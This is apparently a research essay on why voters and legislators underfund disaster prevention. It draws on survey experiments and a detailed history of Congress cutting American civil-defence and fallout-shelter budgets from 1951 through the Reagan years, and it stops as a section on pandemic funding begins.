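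Price also had surprisingly little effect on respondents' support. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, on a river that floods once every ten years, and varied its construction cost. Average support was about 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Because support was almost as high at seven times the price, a legislature can't learn much from it about how large a programme voters would accept.

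Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found stronger support for prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the questionnaire mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, so the idea of prevention did not come only from the survey.

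Arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only slightly. Gilens and colleagues showed respondents reasons for favouring each kind of spending. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the reasons for relief. Support for putting relief first fell similarly, from 0.61 to 0.55. Respondents did not find the danger of corruption a very persuasive reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Gailmard and Patty's result depends on.

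The COVID-19 pandemic might have inflated these numbers. In autumn 2023, Gilens and colleagues asked another 2,104 people the main questions. Support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for relief, but respondents still clearly put prevention first for both natural and public health disasters.

In one survey, 69% of people would put prevention first, but in another the median person gave it slightly less than half the money. Wording may explain much of the difference. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. Bechtel and Mannino asked only about "preparing for disasters". An appropriations committee deciding on a real programme can't assume that it will work.

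In *Prevention or relief* (2026), participants read about a fictional community facing a flood and rated either a relief policy or a prevention policy, rather than ranking the two. Support for relief was no higher than support for prevention. When the story described the residents as uncooperative with government policies, participants were less willing to pay for relief but no less willing to pay for prevention. People seem to consider whether victims deserve help much more when judging relief than when judging prevention.

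### From opinions to votes

Gilens and colleagues also asked respondents to judge four imaginary governors seeking re-election. One had increased spending on prevention and another had declined to, while the other two had made the same choices about relief. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to do it. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

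This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but the relief half of the experiment is hard to compare with a real election. The survey respondents had not been flooded or received money from the governor, and in Healy and Malhotra's election data, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. The experiment is better evidence that people would reward prevention if they heard about it.

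Ballot measures avoid that problem because voters can see the spending they are voting on. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 9 of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters in a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the result shows only that prevention does about as well as other proposals. Legislatures also put some of these measures on the ballot soon after a disaster, when they could expect voters to approve them.

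Surveys taken before such votes may be reasonably reliable. The researchers found one statewide poll they could check against the result, on a 2006 California bond for flood protection. Among respondents with an opinion, 59.6% planned to vote for the bond, and 64.3% of voters did.

Voters may strongly support the spending in surveys but not reward it at the polls because they rarely hear about it. The top of the 95% range for Healy and Malhotra's preparedness estimate is a small gain in votes. If everyone who heard about the spending reacted as strongly as people did to the imaginary governor, by 9.9 points, that gain would put a rough upper limit on the share of voters who could have known about it. The last column gives this limit.

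| Preparedness spending per person | Total in a county of 100,000 | Largest vote gain the data allow | Largest share of voters who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.05 points | 0.5% |
| $10 | $1 million | 0.16 points | 1.6% |
| $100 | $10 million | 0.31 points | 3.2% |

Lack of publicity can explain why small grants win no votes, since it is easy to believe that fewer than 1 in 200 voters had heard of a $100,000 planning grant. Small grants made up most of what Healy and Malhotra observed, as average preparedness spending was under $2 per person in the three years before each election. Lack of publicity explains less about large projects, because it is harder to believe that only 3% of voters had heard of a $10 million levee. Voters probably also react less to large projects in a real election than in a survey, where nothing else competes for their attention.

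The findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Healy and Malhotra have good evidence that presidents gained no votes from prevention, but weak evidence about why. Gilens and colleagues have good evidence that most people approve of prevention in principle. Under either account, a politician deciding whether to fund a levee has much the same incentive, unless someone will tell voters about the levee.

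In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, urges officials to feel "emboldened" to spend more. He thinks a backlash is unlikely if a project isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent. These conditions are hard to meet. The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would also accept prevention if they were sure it wasn't wasteful.

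### What legislators believe

Legislators act on what they think voters want, and they may be wrong. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary, when people were given figures on their state's spending and past losses, they wanted on average about six times the current spending on each. Legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but they believed their constituents cared more about relief.

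They also reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. An accurate poll of what voters want would not fix this, because a legislator could know that most constituents favour a levee and still expect none of them to change their vote over it. After a flood, the same legislator hears from hundreds of people who want help this week. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officeholders may respond more to small, vocal groups than to their constituents as a whole. Relief creates such groups, while support for prevention can be broad and even strong without getting as much of a lawmaker's attention.

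The Anderson survey measured what people wanted to spend. 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the survey, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, says that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by acting on voters' support for preparedness. The survey doesn't establish that, and nobody has shown that members of Congress who vote for more prevention do better at the next election.

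Publicity can influence officials even before it influences voters. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mullin and Hansen told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase.

The closest evidence on Congress concerns regulation. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members whose districts had suffered a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and that they lost votes at later elections. The change came mainly from members in safe seats, who could better withstand the loss. Voters may object more to regulation than to spending because regulation imposes visible costs on particular businesses and households.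 But if members in competitive seats think supporting prevention would also lose them votes, they will leave it to colleagues in safer seats.

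## How appropriations committees cut American fallout-shelter plans

A preventive programme needs the approval of the appropriations committees, whatever members of Congress think voters want. The committees reviewed American civil defence funding for more than 30 years, and their hearings and reports show fairly clearly why they kept cutting it.

Many of the plans centred on shelters. A blast shelter has to withstand a nearby explosion, but a fallout shelter only has to shield people from the radioactive dust that settles downwind afterwards, so a solid basement may be enough.

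Much of the history of these plans comes from people who worked for the programme. Blanchard wrote *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (1986) as a civil defence planner at FEMA, and he believed that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives. *Our Missing Shield* was written under contract for FEMA and takes some of its figures from Blanchard's thesis, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) is much more sceptical about shelters, but it also puts Congress's funding at about a tenth of what Truman requested. It attributes the programme's decline mainly to public indifference, while Blanchard puts more of the blame on presidents and Congress. It dates the Federal Civil Defense Administration to December 1950. Blanchard's date of December 1949 must be a mistake, because he describes the agency as a response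 to the Korean War, which began in June 1950.

### Three refusals, 1951 to 1953

In March 1951 Truman requested $403 million as the first instalment of a programme that the agency expected to cost about $3 billion. The House cut the request to $186.8 million, including $75 million for shelters. The Senate Appropriations Committee cut it to $84 million, with nothing for shelters. Congress finally appropriated $31.75 million.

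The request came at a bad time. When Truman set up the agency, China had just entered the Korean War, and some officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union would next attack Europe or even the United States. By March the front in Korea was stabilising and no Soviet attack had come.

Senior members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Clarence Cannon and Albert Thomas, also thought shelters were not a federal matter. The 1950 civil defence law made civil defence primarily a state and local responsibility. The committees therefore told the agency to limit itself to training, planning and guidance, and not to buy "expensive things" such as shelters and stockpiles. But the same law directed the agency to provide for shelters where appropriate and allowed it to match state spending on supplies and equipment. By refusing the money, the appropriators overrode part of a law Congress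 had passed only months before.

The agency's own witnesses made its request easy to refuse. At various times its officials had talked about huge underground community shelters, subsidies for family shelters, and surveys of existing buildings. When the House committee asked how the agency had arrived at a figure as round as $250 million, an official replied that the job was massive and that this seemed a good first start. Nobody could tell the committee exactly what the money would buy or how many lives it might save.

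Millard Caldwell, the agency's head, did further damage by saying that complete protection would cost $300 billion, about 100 times the cost of the actual plan. The figure was an offhand guess at the price of deep blast shelters for every American, which the agency did not intend to build. In later debates, members treated $300 billion as the price of a merely adequate system and argued that spending a few million dollars towards it would be foolish.

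That argument holds only if a partial system is nearly useless, but the figures the agency gave the Senate Appropriations Committee in September 1951 suggested otherwise.

| Type of work | People sheltered | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor changes to existing buildings | 6 million | $60 million | $10 |
| Major changes to existing buildings | 8 million | $320 million | $40 |
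| New shelters | 15 million | $1,350 million | $90 |

The cheapest work came first, so a small appropriation would have bought more shelter per dollar than a large one. These figures were only for shelter places, and the agency could not say how many of the people in them would survive, because that depended on the size of the bombs and how much warning people had.

The agency asked for the same $250 million for shelters in each of the next two years. In June 1952 Caldwell told the House committee that the money would provide shelter for more than 15 million people, or about $33 a person including matching funds from the states. Congress again voted nothing for shelters. Caldwell's better figures did not change the outcome, perhaps because the agency had already lost the committees' trust. Blanchard thinks the first hearings left a lasting bad impression.

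Many members also seem to have believed that the armed forces could stop an attack. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter accidentally encouraged this belief in August 1951, when he told the Senate committee that the country was reasonably safe from "attack", by which he meant invasion. He corrected himself two weeks later at a hearing held by Senator Estes Kefauver, a supporter of civil defence. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defence, said that no one could expect to shoot down many more than a third of the incoming bombers.

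Kefauver and Caldwell both argued that Congress should either support civil defence properly or abolish it, but Congress did neither. Kefauver and a few colleagues tried to restore money on the Senate and House floors, but the agency had justified its requests so vaguely that they had little to argue with. For fiscal 1953 Congress voted $46 billion for military defence and $43 million for civil defence, less than 0.1% as much. Caldwell resigned in November 1952. Truman publicly criticised the cuts but, Blanchard notes, had higher priorities and never made the cuts a major issue.

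The committees' refusal to fund public shelters soon looked wiser than their reasons for it. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one the following August. In June 1953 the agency's new head, Val Peterson, told the House committee that it had been right to reject the shelters, since more powerful weapons could turn them into "death traps" in large cities. If Congress had funded the shelters in 1951, they might have needed expensive changes within three years, though some would still have protected people further from the explosions.

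### The plan Eisenhower stopped

Peterson at first preferred to evacuate the cities. President Eisenhower agreed with the appropriators that civil defence was mostly a state and local job, and evacuation cost the federal government much less than shelters. But a 1954 hydrogen bomb test contaminated about 7,000 square miles, which showed that people who escaped the blast might die of radiation on the road. One plan was for evacuees to shelter in roadside trenches covered with tarpaper. Long-range missiles would soon reduce the warning time to minutes.

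By May 1956 Peterson had changed his mind and told a House subcommittee that Caldwell's shelter plans had been sensible. That December he proposed spending $32 billion, including $22 billion to $23 billion to protect 100 million people from blast and fire, or about $225 per person. Fallout shelters for another 68 million people in rural areas would cost $6.8 billion, or $100 per person.

Eisenhower had a panel of outside experts study the proposal. Its chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, who also chaired the boards of the Ford Foundation and the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. The panel soon widened its inquiry to all of American defence. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November 1957 that the panel had concentrated mainly on deterring an attack.

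The Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), known as the Gaither report, proposed spending $19 billion over five years to strengthen the forces that could strike back at the Soviet Union. It rated these measures as being of the "highest value" and gave somewhat lower priority to another $25 billion for protecting civilians. Blanchard describes the $25 billion as the cost of fallout shelters alone. *Our Missing Shield*, which gives a more detailed account of the report, says that the sum also covered air defences and work on missile defence, so the shelters would have cost less.

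The panel wanted fallout shelters across the country but advised against building many blast shelters yet. It found no other defence likely to save more lives than fallout shelters for the same money. It also admitted that the full $44 billion would require higher taxes, more debt, cuts elsewhere, and probably slower highway construction.

Leo Hoegh, who had replaced Peterson, supported the shelters in the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, and estimated that they might save 50 million lives. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that a massive programme could make America's NATO allies think it was preparing for war. Others said that the country should rely on the threat of retaliation, and that it could lose the economic competition with the Soviet Union if it spent too much on defence. The armed forces were also unenthusiastic, because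 shelters might take money from weapons.

Gordon Gray, who ran the government's mobilisation office, had more practical doubts. He found the recommendations unclear and complained that they included no plan for paying, according to minutes that the human-rights group ICAAD has put online. He wanted to accept the idea of shelters but spend substantial sums on research first. In a later report to the council, which the State Department has published, a committee found that engineers already knew enough to build an effective system of fallout shelters, although more research could make them cheaper.

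Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme. Blanchard attributes this to the president's desire for a balanced budget, his efforts to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, and opposition from close advisers such as Dulles. Blanchard also assumes that Eisenhower knew how much trouble a multibillion-dollar shelter request would have in Congress. If so, the appropriations committees helped to stop the plan without holding a hearing on it, but that would be hard to prove because the other reasons could have been enough to stop it.

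Eisenhower also had reason to be wary of the Gaither panel's alarm about Soviet strength. In 1976 a speaker for a joint committee of the U.S. Congress said the panel's report had "invented the first missile gap", meaning a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. That error weakens the panel's case for urgency more than its case for fallout shelters, which would have been useful in any large nuclear war.

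In May 1958 Hoegh announced a much smaller National Shelter Policy. The government would survey a sample of existing buildings, build a few prototypes, put fallout shelters in new federal buildings, and encourage families to protect themselves, but it would not pay for mass construction. Representative Chet Holifield, who had spent years pressing for a national shelter system, said that the blood was on the administration's hands until it offered a real programme, and would be on Congress's head if Congress then rejected it.

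### What Congress voted each year

The table gives requests and appropriations by fiscal year, with annual averages for the quieter later periods. It leaves out 1961 to 1964, when President Kennedy's shelter programme briefly brought much more money, and 1981 and 1982, when requests grew only modestly. The figures up to 1980 come from *Our Missing Shield* and the last two rows from Blanchard.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Voted ($ million) | Funding ratio |
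|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.75 | 8% |
| 1952 | 535.0 | 75.3 | 14% |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 | 7% |
| 1954 | 150.0 | 46.5 | 31% |
| 1955 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 56% |
| 1956 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 91% |
| 1957 | 123.2 | 93.6 | 76% |
| 1958 | 130 to 150 | 39.3 | 26% to 30% |
| 1959 | 74.1 | 43.0 | 58% |
| 1960 | 101.7 | 52.9 | 52% |
| 1965–69, average | 174.7 | 92.1 | 53% |
| 1970–76, average | 86.0 | 82.1 | 95% |
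| 1977–80, average | 93.6 | 93.9 | 100% |
| 1983 | 252 | 147.8 | 59% |
| 1984 | 253 | 169.0 | 67% |

The 1954 request was Truman's last, and Eisenhower reduced it to $125 million. *Our Missing Shield* gives two different figures for 1958, $130 million and $150 million.

In the years covered up to 1980, requests ranged from about $74 million to $600 million, but Congress always voted between about $32 million and $107 million. The committees seem to have had a rough idea of what civil defence should get and to have cut larger requests down to it. As in the Eisenhower years, the share of requests that Congress granted rose in the 1970s mainly because presidents asked for less. Inflation also reduced the programme's real funding, so that the $100 million for 1980 was worth about $80 million in 1977 prices.

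### Reagan's evacuation plan

In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed a seven-year civil defence programme costing about $4.2 billion. FEMA, which had taken over civil defence in 1979, requested $252 million for the first year. FEMA's March 1982 paper appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982), a collection of material for and against civil defence.

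FEMA wanted to be able to evacuate most of the 145 million people who lived in large cities or near important military sites. They would leave over several days during a severe crisis and shelter from fallout in the countryside. FEMA expected 40% of Americans to survive a large attack under the existing programme, and up to 80% under the new one if the plans were good and there were several days' warning.

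Critics doubted that evacuation would work. Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist, had argued in 1979 against a similar plan under President Jimmy Carter. He asked where millions of people would find food and shelter, and pointed out that the enemy could aim a few missiles at wherever they had fled. Representative Thomas Downey argued that people caught on the road would be in more danger than if they had stayed at home. Richard Barnet of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group, thought that anyone who had tried to leave a city on a holiday weekend could see the problem.

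FEMA replied that people in earlier evacuations had mostly followed instructions that made sense to them. It said many would leave a threatened city whatever the government advised, so it was better to have a plan. It also considered a surprise attack highly unlikely, and argued that the Soviet Union would need to evacuate its own cities before a war, which would give Americans time to evacuate theirs. This was a fair answer to the claim that there would be no warning, but not to the question of how the countryside would feed and shelter so many people.

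Other critics thought the plan could make war more likely. An evacuation might look like preparation for a first strike and tempt the other side to attack before it was complete. John Bennett, a theologian, argued that even planning an evacuation would accustom Americans to the idea of nuclear war and might persuade them that they could survive one. Barnet feared that people who prepared for war would come to see it as inevitable.

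Supporters thought civil defence would help prevent war, because the Soviet Union would be less tempted to attack or threaten a country that could protect its people. Representative Ken Kramer described a crisis in which the Soviet Union emptied its cities over about four days. A war might then kill 150 million Americans and 15 million Soviet citizens, and Kramer did not know how a president could resist Soviet demands. Paul Ramsey, another theologian, objected on moral grounds to mutual assured destruction, which relies on each side's ability to destroy the other. He thought many critics opposed civil defence because they had accepted leaving whole populations exposed as hostages.

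Representative William Hughes cited a FEMA estimate that an earlier version of the plan would save 90 million more people than the existing programme for an extra $1.8 billion, or $20 per life. This assumes that the attack happens. If the chance of an attack while the protection lasted were only 1%, the expected cost would be $2,000 per life, which would still be very cheap. The case for the programme therefore depended much less on its price than on whether evacuation would work and whether it would affect the chance of war.

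The less one trusted the evacuation plan, the more one had to worry that the new programme would provoke an attack. On FEMA's figures, an attack would kill 60% of Americans under the existing programme and as few as 20% under the new one. At 20%, and counting only American deaths, the new programme would be worse only if it more than tripled the chance of war. But if evacuation went badly and 50% died, an increase in the chance of war from 5% to 6% would cancel the benefit.

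Reagan asked for a 70% increase in civil defence funding. The House Armed Services Committee authorised the full request, but its Senate counterpart authorised only $144 million. The House Appropriations Committee said that more civil defence was important, but objected to the request because it did not believe the evacuation plan would work. Congress voted $147.8 million, about 6% more than the year before after inflation.

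T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said in 1982 that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He meant that people could dig holes and cover them with doors and earth. It is unclear whether the remark lost the programme any votes, but it made the administration's plan easy to ridicule, much as Caldwell's $300 billion figure had 30 years earlier.

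Presidential support was not enough either. In July 1981 Edward Boland, who chaired the House appropriations subcommittee for civil defence, said he would fund an earlier seven-year plan if the administration backed it. That plan would have cost about $2.3 billion, including $174 million in the first year. Reagan then backed a plan costing almost twice as much, and Congress voted less than $174 million for its first year.

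### A new name for the same request

FEMA tried again for fiscal 1984 by presenting civil defence as preparation for every kind of emergency. Dual use, the idea of using the same people and equipment for wars and natural disasters, was already more than a decade old. Representative Jack Brinkley, one of its main advocates, argued that it gave taxpayers two programmes for the price of one. Floods and tornadoes would also give local officials regular practice, whereas they might never test a plan made only for nuclear war.

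But dual use gave opponents a second reason to cut. In 1975 the Defense Department recommended $124 million for fiscal 1977. OMB wanted to cut the programme roughly in half, arguing that it had become too concerned with peacetime disasters, which were a state and local responsibility. After negotiations the administration requested $76 million, for attack preparedness only. Congress voted $87.5 million, the first time it had given civil defence more than a president requested. The extra money suggests that members valued the state and local side of the programme more than OMB did.

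Blanchard had the opposite worry about dual use. He thought that in the 1970s many local directors had lost interest in nuclear war and that the national agency had done little to stop them from spending civil defence money on other hazards. In December 1981 Congress tried to settle the matter with a law that let civil defence funds go towards peacetime disasters as long as this also helped, and did not detract from, preparation for an attack.

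FEMA's 1984 approach, the Integrated Emergency Management System, concentrated on things useful in most emergencies, such as warnings, communications, medical care and shelter. Some of the changes were real. The 205 state planners paid by the federal government would help towns plan for any hazard that allowed time to evacuate. Surveyors would look for buildings that could withstand hurricanes and tornadoes as well as nuclear effects, and radiation specialists would prepare for accidents at power plants.

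Yet FEMA requested $253 million, almost exactly as much as the year before, and still planned to finish by 1989. Only the civil defence part of its budget reflected the new approach. The chairmen of two House subcommittees said that FEMA had changed the words and names but not the substance. The House Appropriations Committee found that the money's basic purpose had not changed and repeated its doubts about evacuation.

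The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, worried that FEMA might do what it had said it would. It warned the agency not to use the money in ways incompatible with preparing for nuclear attack, and authorised $161.5 million. FEMA could hardly satisfy both committees, since changing the programme enough to reassure the House would have alarmed the Senate. The seven-year plan had called for an average of $600 million a year, but Congress voted $169 million, an increase of about 9% after inflation.

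## What crises add to preventive budgets and how long it lasts

Congress fully funded only one large request for fallout shelters. In the summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin, it approved all $207.6 million that President John F. Kennedy requested on top of the regular civil defence budget. The next year Kennedy asked for $695 million, and Congress approved $113 million.

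Political scientists have two standard explanations for why money comes in bursts like this. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Occasionally a pressing problem or a change of government brings them together and opens a "policy window", when advocates can get a proposal adopted. These windows are short and close when members feel they have dealt with the problem, when another problem takes their attention, or when the people pushing the proposal leave. An agency needs a plan before the crisis because it won't have time to write one during it.

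Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. Attention jumps immediately after such an event and then fades. Birkland found that some kinds of disaster led to much more legislation than others. A community of engineers and scientists was ready to argue for new safety measures after earthquakes, but there was hardly any such group for hurricanes. If Birkland is right, a disaster without organised advocates will mostly lead to disaster relief rather than prevention.

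Neither theory predicts how much money a crisis will bring, and it is easy to explain any failure afterwards by saying the window had closed. The shelter programme is a useful test because it went through two crises in 15 months, and the second was more dangerous.

### The Berlin crisis

Kennedy proposed the programme on 25 May 1961, two months before the Berlin crisis reached its height. He described civil defence as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, and conceded that it could not deter an attack or reliably protect people from blast. On 25 July he warned a television audience of 50 million that the dispute over Berlin could lead to war, and the next day he asked Congress for the money. Time's *All Out Against Fallout* put civil defence spending over the previous decade at $619 million, or 34 cents per person a year. Kennedy's regular and supplemental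 requests for fiscal 1962 together came to half that ten-year total.

Most of the work was ready to start. Surveyors would look for existing buildings that could protect people from fallout, and the government would mark them and stock them with food and water. The Eisenhower administration had already tried such surveys on a small scale. This fits Kingdon's account well, because Congress funded a plan that officials had prepared before the crisis.

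The request also went to a friendlier subcommittee. Kennedy had just moved civil defence into the Defense Department, so the money was part of a larger military spending request. George Mahon, whose House subcommittee reviewed it, was sympathetic and got it through easily, according to *Our Missing Shield*. Albert Thomas, who had cut civil defence requests for a decade, had no say in it.

By September the programme's supporters in the House thought attitudes had changed for good. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) described the new public interest as more substantial and enduring than ever, and treated the first appropriation as only a beginning. Kennedy also expected funding to rise sharply in later years.

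The public was enthusiastic about shelters, but few people built them. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd* reports that civil defence offices gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, yet for every homeowner who built one, at least a hundred did nothing. Many shelters were badly made. One official inspected 30 and found that 27 did not meet the minimum requirements.

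Private shelters also started a bitter moral argument. A Texas hardware dealer told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbours out. A Jesuit priest defended the right to shoot intruders, and other clergy were appalled. Kennedy had encouraged families to build shelters, and the controversy disturbed him. He decided to rely on public shelters and say less about civil defence, although he kept approving large budget requests.

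### The refusal of 1962

Most of the $695 million request was for a proposed shelter incentive programme, under which the federal government would pay up to about two-thirds of the cost of building fallout shelters in schools, hospitals and other non-profit institutions. Each shelter would have to hold at least 50 people, cut radiation to a hundredth of the level outside, and be open to the public in an emergency. The civil defence law allowed only matching grants for this purpose, so Congress had to change the law before it could provide the money.

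In January 1962, Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, gave the civil defence budget back to Thomas's subcommittee, and the administration did not protest. The Armed Services Committees, which had to approve the new law, held no hearings. Thomas then removed $460 million for the incentive programme because no law authorised it, and cut everything else to $75 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $185 million, and the two chambers settled on $113 million.

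In *The President's News Conference* of 5 July, Kennedy (1962) complained that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested", and predicted that once the clouds came back, everyone would ask why the government had not done more. A month later, in his *Letter to the Chairmen of the Senate and House Appropriations Committees* (1962), he wrote that surveyors had already found shelter for 60 million people and that completing the work would cost only $3 to $4 per person. He asked for hearings on the incentive programme early enough for Congress to fund it that fiscal year. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, replied that the country was not ready for it.

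Blanchard gives several reasons for the refusal. The Berlin crisis had passed, and some members still thought civil defence was a job for states and towns. Members had noticed that Kennedy was less committed than before. At the July news conference, a reporter had remarked that the committee had apparently had "no prodding" from him. Thomas also didn't believe in the programme. He thought the country's drugstores already held a good stockpile of medical supplies, and he liked to repeat what the mayor of Hamburg had told him, that the best place to be during the wartime bombing was outdoors.

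Experts gave members more reasons for doubt. Time reported early in 1962 that scientific opinion had probably turned against shelters since the Soviet Union tested enormous bombs in autumn 1961. A 50-megaton explosion might set fire to wooden houses 60 miles away while people sheltered in the basements. Most informed people considered the advice in the government's new fallout booklet far too optimistic.

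It is hard to say how much of the 1962 cut was due to the end of the crisis and how much to Thomas, because both changes came at about the same time. Events after the Cuban missile crisis help to separate the two causes.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Americans across the country asked their local civil defence directors where to go, and some members of Congress openly regretted the recent cuts. But Congress had adjourned for the elections nine days before Kennedy announced the crisis, and by the time it returned in January the danger was over. Kennedy sped up the marking and stocking of shelters, but he got no quick appropriation like the one in 1961.

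The crisis did persuade Vinson to allow hearings. Steuart Pittman, the Pentagon official in charge of civil defence, suggested that a subcommittee under Edward Hébert hold well-publicised hearings to kill the programme or save it. Hébert meant to kill it, and his staff listed almost every known objection: the shelters would not stop blast or fire, children were not in school most of the time, survivors would emerge into a ruined country, and a shelter programme might make war seem acceptable or convince the Soviet Union that the United States planned to strike first.

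The hearings began on 28 May 1963 and lasted eight weeks, with 108 witnesses, by Time's count. Members were bored and hostile at first. Pittman answered their objections one by one. He admitted that fallout shelters would do little for people close to an explosion, but argued they could save 25 million to 65 million others, at a lower cost per life than any other likely method. Many of the opposing witnesses came from peace and religious groups. Blanchard, who favoured the programme, thought their weak testimony also helped change members' minds.

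Hébert ended up lobbying for the bill, which authorised $190 million for the first year. The House passed it in September 1963 by about two to one. This is strong evidence that sceptical legislators can change their minds about prevention when they spend weeks on the details. The crisis had led members to make time for the hearings, but it hadn't convinced them by itself, since they were still hostile seven months after it.

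Thomas was unmoved, and in October his subcommittee cut the civil defence request for fiscal 1964 from $346.9 million to $87.8 million. He announced that "we're not building any fallout shelters, period". The subcommittee also tried to stop the agency from surveying and stocking existing shelters. The final law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-215* (1963), provided more, about $111.6 million, including $41.25 million for research and for surveying, marking and stocking shelters. But it barred the use of any of its money to build shelters. For comparison, the same law provided $60 million towards a supersonic airliner. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-507* repeated the ban in August 1964, with an exception for new federal buildings.

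Two crises and a large majority in the House did not change the mind of Thomas, the subcommittee chairman. Congress had approved the 1961 money when the crisis was at its worst and Thomas was not in charge of the budget, and supporters never had both advantages again.

### The telephone call that never came

The incentive bill still needed the Senate's approval. Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee began hearings in December 1963, just after Kennedy's assassination. Most of its members seemed to favour the bill, but Jackson did not want to lead on the issue unless the new president, Lyndon Johnson, clearly wanted the programme.

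Pittman asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, to get Johnson to sign a short note to Jackson. McNamara sent the White House a memorandum, but for several days Pittman could not find out what had happened to it. On the day of the decision, in early March 1964, he telephoned McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, from outside the hearing room. Bundy wondered whether McNamara was serious about the request and promised to speak to him and call back, but never did. Pittman went in without a message from the president, and Jackson shelved the bill.

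Jackson said publicly that the decision on shelters should wait for one on missile defence, and that the government needed to economise. Pittman had drafted this explanation to protect his staff's morale. But McNamara had been telling Congress that shelters were worth building whether or not there was missile defence. He had also said that missile defence made no sense without shelters, because an enemy could explode bombs upwind of a defended city and let the fallout drift in.

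Pittman later blamed the executive branch for the programme's collapse and thought that Congress would have followed a firm lead. He was not a neutral witness, but Jackson's request for a signal from the president supports his view. Pittman also recalled that as early as November 1961 McNamara had wanted to stop at surveying and stocking, and that Kennedy had overruled him. Yet even if Johnson had sent a note and Congress had passed a new law, Thomas could still have blocked the construction money. Johnson's silence ended the programme's best chance, but it is far from certain that the shelters would have been built with his support.

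### How long the shelter money lasted

The raw funding ratios for these years make Congress look harsher than it was, because much of the money requested was for the incentive programme, which the appropriations committees could not fund until the law changed. The table shows the request for that programme separately, using figures from *Our Missing Shield*.

| Request | Total ($ million) | Already authorised ($ million) | Voted ($ million) | Share of total | Share of authorised part |
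|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 supplemental | 207.6 | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 695.0 | 200.0 | 113.0 | 16% | 57% |
| 1963 supplemental | 61.9 | 61.9 | 15.0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 151.9 | 111.6 | 32% | 73% |
| 1965 | 358.0 | 239.1 | 105.2 | 29% | 44% |

Even with this correction, Congress gave the programme less than three-quarters of what the administration requested for work that was already legal in every year from fiscal 1963 to 1966. The share rose to about 77% in fiscal 1967, but by then the whole request was only $133.4 million.

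In 1977 prices, civil defence received $138 million in fiscal 1961, $580 million in 1962 and $285 million in 1963, so two-thirds of the increase was gone after one year. The rest disappeared more slowly, and by 1969 funding had fallen to $111 million, less than before the Berlin crisis. The administration made some of these cuts itself. McNamara told a House committee in 1966 that he could use more money but did not expect Congress to provide it, and by 1969 the yearly request had fallen to $77.3 million.

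The single year of full funding still achieved a good deal. By November 1963 surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as expected. Building owners had agreed to let 70 million of them be used, and the government had stocked 14 million. One-time funding can cover finding and marking a basement, but food and medicine need replacing, and the government stopped stocking shelters when the original supplies ran out.

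### Bird flu, Ebola and Zika

Later presidents also used crises to ask for money to fight pandemics. Some of it was for the current outbreak, such as treating patients and buying vaccine against a virus already spreading. Only the rest, which was to prepare for the next outbreak, was preventive.

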